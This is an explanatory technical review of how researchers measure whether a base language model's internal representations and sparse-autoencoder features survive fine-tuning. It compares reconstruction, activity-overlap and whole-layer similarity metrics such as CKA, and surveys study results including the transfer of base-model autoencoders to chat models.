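# Do a base model's features survive fine-tuning, and how robust is the overlap?

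## What feature overlap means and how it is measured

Most large language models are trained in two stages before they reach users. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model, which means they continue training from its weights on smaller and more selective data. Fine-tuning can make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation, refuse harmful requests or do better at mathematics. A chat model is a base model fine-tuned for instructions and conversation.

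Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal signals represent, have put much of their effort into base models. How much of that work they would have to redo for a fine-tuned model depends on how many of the base model's features survive. Researchers have measured the overlap between base and fine-tuned features in a fair number of models, mostly open ones with nine billion parameters or fewer, and the results do not all agree. This is partly because models and training methods differ, and partly because "overlap" refers to several different quantities.

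### How a fine-tuned model descends from its base

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts with example answers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the example answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. Each step makes the example answers a little more probable.

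Preference fine-tuning starts from judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning does not need human judges when a program can check the answer. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, for example, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only when it got the right number and put it inside the requested answer tags.

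These methods change a model's weights but keep the same layers and width. The fine-tuned model is also identical to its base when training begins, so it makes sense to compare the two coordinate by coordinate. Chopra's experiments and the main ones by Du and colleagues start from an instruction-tuned model rather than a true base model, so "starting model" is the safer term there.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

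At each token position, a transformer carries a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so earlier layers can influence later ones only through it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the main model Du and colleagues use, the vector has 1,536 numbers. A single number seldom stands for anything a person could name. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, and that it tolerates directions that are not at right angles because only a few features are active at once.

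Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small auxiliary network to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of $M$, with $M$ much larger than $n$. An encoder first gives every dictionary entry a score:

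$$\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}.$$

An activation function then sets most scores to zero, $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{z})$. Cunningham and colleagues used a ReLU, which removes negative scores. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores. A JumpReLU SAE keeps each score that exceeds a threshold learned for that entry, and leaves it at full strength. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, chose the JumpReLU because it lets the number of active entries vary from token to token. Finally a decoder adds up what is left:

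$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th column of the decoder. Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$, plus a sparsity penalty on $\mathbf{f}$ in the ReLU and JumpReLU versions. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, consisting of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the encoder's rule for when it is active. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call these entries latents, because it is still a hypothesis that they match the concepts the language model uses.

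As a small example, let the residual stream have two dimensions and the dictionary three directions, $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.6,0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, the biases are zero, and TopK keeps only the largest positive score. The activation $(3,4)$ then scores 3, 4 and $0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot4=5$. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder returns $5\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)$, which matches the input exactly. The activation $(3.2,3.8)$ scores 3.2, 3.8 and 4.96, and the decoder returns about $(2.98,3.97)$, which is close to the input but not exact. A JumpReLU with all thresholds at 4.5 would give the same two results.

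### Three claims under one phrase

The claim that a base model's features survive fine-tuning can refer to reconstruction, activity, or directions. In the first sense, a frozen SAE, trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, reconstructs the new activations about as well as the old. In the second, the same features are active on the same tokens in both models. In the third, separate SAEs trained on the two models have matching directions in their dictionaries.

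The miniature SAE shows that reconstruction and feature directions can survive fine-tuning completely even when activity is lost. Suppose the base model gives three tokens, A, B and C, the activations $(5,0)$, $(0,5)$ and $(3,4)$, so that each token activates exactly one feature. Fine-tuning then moves A to $(0,5)$, B to $(3,4)$ and C to $(5,0)$. The frozen SAE still reconstructs all three perfectly, but no token has kept its feature, and a researcher who had labelled feature 1 "token A" would now mistake every C for an A. A fresh SAE trained on the fine-tuned model could learn the same three directions, because the three activation vectors are the same as before.

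### Measures that use the old dictionary

The standard score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2},$$

the SAE's squared error over all tokens $t$, divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. Explained variance is one minus this. FVU is the same whichever features do the reconstructing, which is why the shuffle leaves it at zero. Researchers report it next to L0, the average number of active features per token. L0 is only a count and does not depend on which features are active. In a TopK SAE it hardly moves at all, because $k$ fixes it in advance.

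An error of a given size can matter a lot or a little to the rest of the network. To find out, researchers let the SAE's reconstruction replace the real activation in the middle of the model's computation and see how much worse the model predicts text:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}} .$$

This loss increase is zero when the reconstruction errs only in directions that later layers don't use. Lieberum and colleagues use it as their main measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one. In their tests, FVU was roughly equal for SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs on the output of a single sub-layer, but the loss increase was consistently higher on the residual stream, where an error affects all later computation.

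Some work reports "loss recovered" instead,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) scores its SAEs against a zeroed activation in much the same way. The ratio flatters. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model, so the denominator is huge: with invented losses of 2.5 for the model, 2.8 with the SAE and 12.5 with zeros, the SAE "recovers" 97% of the loss and still leaves a gap of 0.3, which for a language model is large.

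For activity, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap. If $A_0$ is the set of features active on a token in the base model and $A_1$ the set active on the same token after fine-tuning, then

$$J = \frac{|A_0 \cap A_1|}{|A_0 \cup A_1|}.$$

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this formula to compare a prompt with an altered version of it, and also reports the share of $A_1$ that is newly active and the share of $A_0$ that is no longer active. Jaccard overlap does not change when active features get stronger or weaker, as long as none crosses zero. It is also rather sensitive to features near the cutoff for being active. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change in the activation can swap the feature ranked $k$ with the one just behind it, which lowers the overlap as much as losing a dominant feature would.

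Activation strength needs its own measure. Two are in use for feature drift, which is a change in when or how strongly an existing feature is active. Du and colleagues measure the change in a feature's mean activation, $\Delta_f = \bar a_f(\text{after}) - \bar a_f(\text{before})$. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes the frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system and averages the absolute change in activation over tokens. The two measures can give different results. In the shuffled toy model, every feature fires at strength 5 on one token out of three both before and after, but on a different token, so $\Delta_f$ is zero for every feature while the average absolute change is 3.3.

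Cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

applies to raw activations as well as to the SAE's codes $\mathbf{f}$. Chopra computes it between the two models at each token, then averages over tokens and texts. It is unaffected by a change in a vector's length. It also stays high if all activations share one large common component, however much the remainder moves, so a raw cosine near 1 is weak evidence that the finer structure is intact.

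Reconstruction and feature activity separated only mildly when Du and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. At layer 27, the Jaccard overlap of active features with the starting model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, while the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. If 0.716 is typical of a single input, about 27 of its 32 active features stayed on and five were replaced. The SAE was trained on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, which favours reconstruction and means it was not strictly a frozen SAE. It also missed about half the variance from the start, and the drift measurements cover only the last token of each prompt.

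Reconstruction can also worsen more than the features' usefulness does, so FVU alone can greatly overstate the damage. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied models over successive generations of self-consuming training, in which models learn from model-generated text. In Gemma, the SAE's reconstruction drifted strongly, and the drift increased with depth. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features identify a known concept, showed a clear and lasting decline only at the middle layer. Probing results stayed largely stable at the early layer and fluctuated at the late one.

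### Matching separately trained dictionaries

With one SAE per model there is no shared numbering, and feature 4,000 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 4,000 in the other. Researchers therefore look for each feature's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine:

$$m_i = \max_j \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j)\right| ,$$

and report the share of features with $m_i$ above a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.9, lets several features share one partner, and averages the results of matching in both directions. Since the formula contains only directions, the score is the same whether the matched features fire on the same tokens or on entirely different ones. It does drop if one model's activation space has rotated relative to the other's.

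A weakness of this measure is that it also depends on how the SAEs were trained. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds only partly agree. The same work found an overlap of only 0.198 between such SAEs at one layer, though the overlap rose with longer training. Agreement also depends on the SAE's architecture. Du and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions of the most amplified features. The sparse kinds agreed with one another at a cosine of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected of random directions but far below the 1 of identical directions. A low match between a base model and its chat model therefore means little without a seed baseline, which is the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds.

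Alternatively, features can be matched by activity, using the Jaccard overlap between the sets of tokens on which they fire, rather than between sets of features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prefers this method for an SAE whose decoder columns may contain only a few non-zero entries. Such a column cannot point the same way as an ordinary dense one, even if the two features fire on the same text, so matching by decoder cosine would wrongly classify the feature as new. Activity matching is biased against rare features, because they fire on few tokens and small sets seldom overlap by much.

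### Measures that need no dictionary

An older group of measures compares whole layers and does not involve features at all. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models on the same $n$ tokens, one row per token, after subtracting each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear form is

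$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

with $\|\cdot\|_F$ the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to tabulate the dot product between every pair of tokens in each model and ask how well the two tables agree. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, for example, compute it between a pretrained model and each of its fine-tuning checkpoints, so that a fall from 1 measures the distance travelled.

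Rotating all activations together leaves every dot product unchanged, and so linear CKA does not change either. Nor does it change under uniform rescaling or a constant shift. Stretching some directions more than others does alter it. A frozen SAE has no such tolerance for rotation, because its directions stay where they were. Turn the three toy activations by 90 degrees, to $(0,5)$, $(-5,0)$ and $(-4,3)$, and set the result beside the earlier shuffle:

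| Compared with the toy base model | Tokens shuffled | All activations rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| FVU of the frozen SAE (0 before) | 0 | 1.54 |
| L0 (1 before) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap of active features | 0 | 0 |
| Mean cosine of raw activations | 0.47 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.33 | 1 |

CKA is perfect after the rotation, even though the SAE does worse than guessing the mean. The shuffle lowers CKA to a third but leaves the SAE's reconstruction perfect. Fine-tuning has no particular reason to rotate the whole space, but the example shows that high CKA between a base model and its fine-tuned version does not by itself justify using the base model's SAE on the fine-tuned version.

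Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) tolerates still more. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) sets out the procedure. One keeps the leading principal components of $X$ and of $Y$ that account for 99% of the variance, finds the pairs of linear combinations that correlate best between the two, and averages the resulting correlations $\rho_i$:

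$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i ,$$

where $k$ is the smaller of the two numbers of components. Any invertible linear change, uneven stretching included, leaves the score alone as long as the cut keeps the same subspace. Kornblith and colleagues proved that full tolerance of this kind has a price. Once a layer is at least as wide as the number of examples, a measure that is invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same result for any representation of full rank. Language models have residual streams more than a thousand numbers wide, so a few hundred prompts with one vector each are too few for plain canonical correlation. SVCCA's cut eases the problem only if it leaves far fewer components than examples.

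Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where it allows a comparison of two brains, or a brain and a model, without first *Representational geometry*'s "correspondence mapping" between their units. For each system one builds a matrix $D$ of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the entries above the diagonal:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho\big(\text{vec}(D_X),\,\text{vec}(D_Y)\big).$$

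Sources differ on whether RSA is invariant to rotation. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) says it is, while the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists it as not invariant by default and adds that the answer depends on the dissimilarity measure. Both can be right, because rotation preserves Euclidean and cosine distances but not correlation distance, which first subtracts each vector's mean over the units. If RSA compares dissimilarities with a rank correlation such as Spearman's, it is also unaffected by any change that preserves their order.

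These choices substantially change the measured result. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found an average drift of 25.1% when measured as one minus a Spearman RSA on cosine distances, but 12.9% with the corresponding CKA measure. Raju, who is promoting his own RSA-family metric, concludes that CKA underestimates the change. That is possible, since the directions of largest variance dominate CKA. But a rank correlation and a normalised dot product are on different scales, so the twofold difference does not show that either measures the size of the change correctly.

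## Similarity of whole layers before and after fine-tuning

To compare whole layers before and after fine-tuning, researchers run the same text through both versions of a model and compute a similarity score, such as CKA, at every layer. In most models examined so far, the score stays high through the early layers and falls near the end.

### History: BERT and its relatives

BERT-style encoders read a whole passage at once and usually classify it by passing the final vector of a special classification token to the output layer. Merchant and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning mainly changed BERT's top layers and left the lower ones stable, according to the summary in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026).

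Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, computed CKA on the classification token in three other encoders, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, over twelve tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed close to the untuned model, while the later layers resembled one another but no layer of the untuned model. In an ALBERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the division came after roughly the tenth of 24 layers. ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot replaced words, showed no such clear division.

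The classification token is a somewhat extreme case, because fine-tuning can overwrite its vector without harming anything else the task needs. In a chat model, by contrast, almost every position still has to help predict the next token.

### Language models that generate text

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared layers before and after fine-tuning at the level of ordinary tokens. They fine-tuned each of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two for sentiment, two for question answering and two for English-to-French translation. They updated all the weights, using roughly 10,000 to 36,000 examples per dataset and one to three passes through the data.

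For every model and task, the largest changes came between about the 90th percentile of depth and the final layer. These are the last three or four of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers and the last one or two of GPT-2 Small's 12. Li and colleagues describe these changes as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9". They probably mean that CKA fell to those values, since a fall of that size would leave almost no similarity.

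A CKA of 0.7 to 0.9 is a larger change than it looks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two models' centred tables of dot products between inputs. At a CKA of 0.9, the angle is 26 degrees, and the part of the fine-tuned model's table that differs from the base model's is about half as large as the part that matches it. At 0.7, the angle is 46 degrees and the two parts are about equal.

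Griffiths and Musolesi found a still deeper fall in similarity, to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deep layers, again with stable early layers. Their models had only two to eight layers and at most 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, and they fine-tuned them to pick out the words in a sentence that answer questions such as who did something. The models had a lot left to learn, since the largest had an F1 score of 44.7 with the transformer layers frozen and 65.8 with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also replaced the next-token output with a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, so the late layers no longer had to support next-token prediction.

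How much fine-tuning changes the late layers depends on the task and on how freely the training method can change the weights. *SliceFine* (2025) compares models before and after restricted fine-tuning at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7, where a higher rank lets the weights change in more independent directions. On two paraphrase datasets, CKA in the final layer stayed high even at the larger ranks. On sentiment and grammaticality tasks, it fell in the upper layers as the rank increased.

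The pattern of similarity across layers seems to be reproducible. In one example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA on 150 prompts was lowest at the third-to-last layer, and the results correlated at 0.99 across three fine-tuning seeds and across paraphrased prompts.

Part of the pattern arises because changes accumulate in the residual stream. The activation at layer 20 contains everything earlier layers have written, so it includes their changes as well as its own. CKA would therefore tend to fall with depth even if fine-tuning had altered each layer's weights equally, and a low value at one layer does not necessarily mean that training changed that layer much. But accumulation alone does not easily explain a sharp fall confined to the last tenth of the network. Those layers prepare the output, which a new task usually changes first.

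Researchers can also use CKA to compare the layers of a single model with one another. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) does this and reports that the layers where the score shifts abruptly correspond to those most susceptible to change during fine-tuning.

### A model that controls robots

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. They compared OpenVLA, which outputs movements as discrete tokens, with OpenVLA-OFT, which its developers fine-tuned to output continuous values. Both are built around a 32-layer Llama 2 network. The researchers gave both models the same 50 images from each of four suites of simulated tasks, averaged each model's activations at each layer, and took the cosine similarity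 of the two averages. They also compared OFT models fine-tuned on different suites with one another, using 30 images per comparison.

| Layer | OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT | OFT models tuned on different suites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 | |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 | 0.998–0.999 (layer 16) |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 | 0.973–0.992 |

Grant and colleagues attribute the dip at layer 0 to a difference in input embeddings. At the last layer, the change in output format mattered more than the choice of tasks, which makes sense because that layer feeds the output.

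These figures do not show that the robot model changed less than the models compared with CKA, because the two measures use different parts of the activations. Linear CKA subtracts the mean activation before comparing, whereas the cosine here compares only the means. Averaging over 50 images also removes whatever distinguishes one image from another, so a cosine above 0.999 in the first half of the network is weak evidence that individual features there are intact.

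### Whether the layers that change most matter most

Phang and colleagues found evidence that the changes a model needs from fine-tuning are largely complete before the top layers, where the similarity curve drops, and that the top layers mostly pass them on. They fed the output of an intermediate layer straight into the fine-tuned classifier, which amounts to deleting the layers above. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to sort Yelp reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them, even though its late layers resembled the untuned model least. Fine-tuning the lower layers was still necessary, because performance was very poor when they used the untuned model's intermediate layers and trained only a new classifier on top. ELECTRA was again the exception, and lost performance quickly with even one or two layers removed.

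Li and colleagues approached the question through edge attribution patching (EAP), a method that estimates how much each connection inside a model contributes to a task. They corrupted the input by masking its informative words, and scored the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big\langle \nabla_{\mathbf{a}_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\; \mathbf{a}_v(x)-\mathbf{a}_v(x')\big\rangle\right| ,$$

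where $x'$ is the corrupted input, $\mathbf{a}_v$ the activation arriving at $v$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's margin for the right answer over the best wrong one. A high score means that the corruption changes the activation a lot and that the answer is sensitive to the change. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores by layer.

Those 400 connections alone preserved at least 90% of the original performance. Replacing their activations with corrupted ones cut performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore finds parts that matter, although the large effect of corrupting random connections suggests that much of the network matters somewhat. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the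 size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with causal relevance.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. Li and colleagues compared importance with changes in attention, which they measured separately from CKA, and they did not report a correlation coefficient by layer. EAP also identifies the parts that the fine-tuned model relies on, and the model may have relied on the same parts before fine-tuning. A layer that already detected sentiment after pretraining can be vital to the task without changing. Testing whether the *change* in a layer matters would require putting the base model's activations back into the fine-tuned model at that layer and measuring how much performance drops, which Li and colleagues did not do.

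One of their experiments comes closer. They froze the components that two tasks had in common, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations they report, the model did better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. So changes to important components do affect performance, at least on other tasks. But freezing almost any part of the model may limit forgetting, and they report no control in which they froze an equal number of other components.

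Grant and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. They recorded a robot policy's activations during one task and injected them while the policy attempted another. With π0.5, the robot followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, heading for where the objects had been during the recording. Grant and colleagues infer that fine-tuned models learn movement programs tied to fixed positions, and that these programs are in the layers that change most. However, they injected activations into the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action network, and compared layers before and after fine-tuning in OpenVLA. Because the claim combines results from two different models, it does not refute Li and colleagues. It may also be that the layers that change most are more likely to be the important ones when fine-tuning introduces a new kind of output.

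### What a high score can hide

CKA hardly responds to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to study system prompts rather than fine-tuning, proves that the first-order effects of a perturbation cancel. CKA therefore falls only with the square of the perturbation's size, like the cosine of a small angle. If the change to the table of dot products is a tenth as large as the table itself, CKA is still 0.995.

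A more serious problem for anyone interested in features is that a few directions of high variance can dominate the score. Suppose the activations have variance $\lambda_i$ along their $i$-th principal component, and one deletes some components entirely. The CKA between the original and what remains is

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i}\lambda_i^2}} .$$

CKA squares the variance of each direction, so high-variance directions count far more than their share of the total variance. If a layer has one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1 each, the large direction holds half of the total variance. Deleting all hundred small directions leaves CKA with the original layer at 0.995, while deleting only the large one lowers it to 0.10.

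This weighting suppresses sparse features. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, at a strength equal to the standard deviation of the dominant direction, has about a thousandth of that direction's variance and a millionth of its weight in the sum. Fine-tuning could delete or add many such features without visibly changing the curve.

In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) tested CKA with controlled changes of this kind. Removing the leading principal component lowered CKA to 0.27, which by the formula above would mean that this component supplied about 93% of the sum of squares. Keeping only the leading components could leave CKA high. Cloos and colleagues (2025), whose work Raju summarises, found that high-variance directions can dominate CKA even when lower-variance directions matter to the task. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*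 (2025) removed the smallest weights in a single transformer layer. CKA remained high in all layers until 40% of that layer's connections were gone, and then fell.

Raju also cites Murphy and colleagues (2024), who showed that the usual CKA estimate is too high when there are few samples and many dimensions. For two unrelated sets of random Gaussian vectors, with $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the expected CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.93 for 150 samples in 2,048 dimensions. Real activations vary in far fewer effective dimensions, so the bias is smaller, but a high CKA from a few hundred prompts with one vector each still deserves suspicion. Comparisons over many thousands of tokens largely avoid this bias.

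Low CKA scores can also be misleading, although *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) treats them as definitive evidence that the relations between inputs have changed fundamentally. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a case in which irrelevant noise alone lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when it has only a sample of the inputs and neurons. A fall in the last layers might therefore partly reflect new variation that the model does not use.

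Harvey and colleagues (2024), whom Raju also cites, provide the best argument for CKA. They show that the score measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over a range of possible decoding tasks. A high value at layer 10 is therefore good evidence that most of what one could easily read from the base model there is still readable after fine-tuning. But a high average does not guarantee that any particular readout is preserved, and each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a particular readout with its own direction and threshold.

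## Autoencoders trained on base models, tested on chat models

Whole-layer similarity scores average over everything one could read from a layer. Running a chat model's activations through a frozen SAE trained on the base model tests the features more directly, because the SAE can reconstruct the activations only from directions it learned before fine-tuning. If chat training added important new directions or rotated the old ones, the reconstruction should get worse.

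The test also has a practical purpose, because training SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute on Gemma Scope. Fine-tuning a model usually takes far less than that, so if every fine-tuned model needed new SAEs, researchers could not train them as fast as new models appeared.

### Two SAEs for each pair of models

Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer between base and chat models, using three pairs: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer of the residual stream and on the same public text dataset, the Pile. They then ran each SAE on both models' activations over 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile. No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, so the base model's SAE fails to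 transfer only to the extent that its error on the chat model exceeds that of the chat model's own SAE. Lieberum and colleagues later followed up these results.

These results are for Mistral-7B at layer 16, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. They exclude a few tokens with very large activations.

| SAE trained on | Tested in | L0 | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
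| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

In the chat model, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat SAE on loss. The base SAE increased loss by 0.10, which means the model gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average. The chat SAE increased it by 0.08, or about 8% less probability. The base SAE was further behind on reconstruction. It missed 39.1% of the variance, compared with 30.8% for the chat SAE, even though it used 126 active features per token and the chat SAE used 101. More active features normally allow a better reconstruction, so the gap would probably have been wider if both SAEs had used the same number.

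Transfer in the other direction was worse. In the base model, the chat SAE raised loss by more than twice as much as the base SAE and explained 15.5 percentage points less variance. Part of this gap may be due to sparsity, since the chat SAE had only 72 active features per token. Chat training may also have weakened some features that the base model uses on ordinary text, making an SAE trained on the chat model less likely to learn them.

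Loss recovered hides nearly all of this. For the base SAE in the chat model, the calculation is

$$\frac{10.37-1.80}{10.37-1.70} \approx 98.85\%,$$

where 1.70 is the chat model's normal loss, 1.80 its loss with the SAE, and 10.37 its loss after zeroing the residual stream. The last figure is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, and so it is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all of them. Mistral's layers have no bias terms, which means that a residual stream set to zero stays at zero to the end and the model has no information left to predict with. Measured against this baseline, an SAE would have to raise loss by 0.087 to lose a single percentage point, and that is slightly more than all the damage the chat SAE does. Kissane and colleagues themselves describe the zero baseline as very unrealistic.

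Loss has a different problem as a measure. In Qwen's chat model, the base SAE reconstructed activations less well than the chat model's own SAE, but raised loss less. It explained 59.2% of the variance against 76.1%, with fewer active features (18 against 27), yet raised loss by only 0.24 against 0.43. This is probably because chat training had made Qwen much worse at predicting the Pile, where its loss rose from 2.29 to 2.99. A base SAE that fails to reproduce part of what chat training added may push the activations back towards the base model, which predicts this text better. If so, the loss increase on ordinary text is biased in favour of base SAEs.

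### Testing on conversations

The Pile is also a poor sample of the text a chat model handles. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but much less similar activations in the later layers on prompts designed to test instruction-following. A transfer test that uses only web text can therefore miss the changes that chat training was meant to produce.

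Kissane and colleagues partly addressed this by having Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. On these answers, the base SAE raised loss by 0.33 and explained 49.7% of the variance, while the chat SAE raised loss by 0.30 and explained 54.4%. The base SAE again came close to the chat SAE, but both roughly tripled the chat model's loss on its own answers, which was normally only 0.16. Both SAEs were trained only on the Pile. An SAE trained on real conversations might have done considerably better than either, which would have made the base SAE's shortfall look larger.

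The loss increase is close to meaningless on the users' instructions. Mistral's base SAE left the loss unchanged at 3.25, and its chat SAE lowered it slightly. In Qwen's chat model, the base SAE lowered the loss from 4.20 to 3.69. Lieberum and colleagues also found that inserting a base SAE sometimes improved the prediction of user prompts in Gemma 2 9B. They point out that developers train chat models to produce good answers, not to predict what users will type, so the training doesn't keep the loss on user text low. Explained variance is more informative here. On Mistral's user prompts, the base SAE explained 52.3% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 62.6%.

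### Tokens with very large activations

Both successful transfers depended on leaving out a few tokens with unusually long activation vectors. Kissane and colleagues rescaled Mistral's activations to an average length of 64 and excluded every token whose activation was longer than 200. This removed about 0.2% of tokens in each version of the model. In the chat model, 53% of the excluded tokens were the marker that opens a text and 46% were newlines. In Qwen's chat model, 0.17% of tokens were excluded, and all were opening markers or in the first ten positions.

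Putting these tokens back changes the results for the base SAE a great deal and those for the chat SAE hardly at all:

| Chat model | SAE | Explained variance without them | With them | Loss increase without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 60.9% | 32.2% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 69.2% | 69.4% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 59.2% | −160.2% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
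| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | 76.1% | 76.2% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The mean squared error of Mistral's base SAE went from 1,327 to 724,350, so about one token in 500 contributed more than 99% of the total error. Because these vectors are so long, even a small proportional change leaves a huge absolute error. The chat SAE avoids this problem because it was trained on the new vectors. The error can also spread, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later tokens, and Kissane and colleagues report cascading errors when they insert the SAE into the running model.

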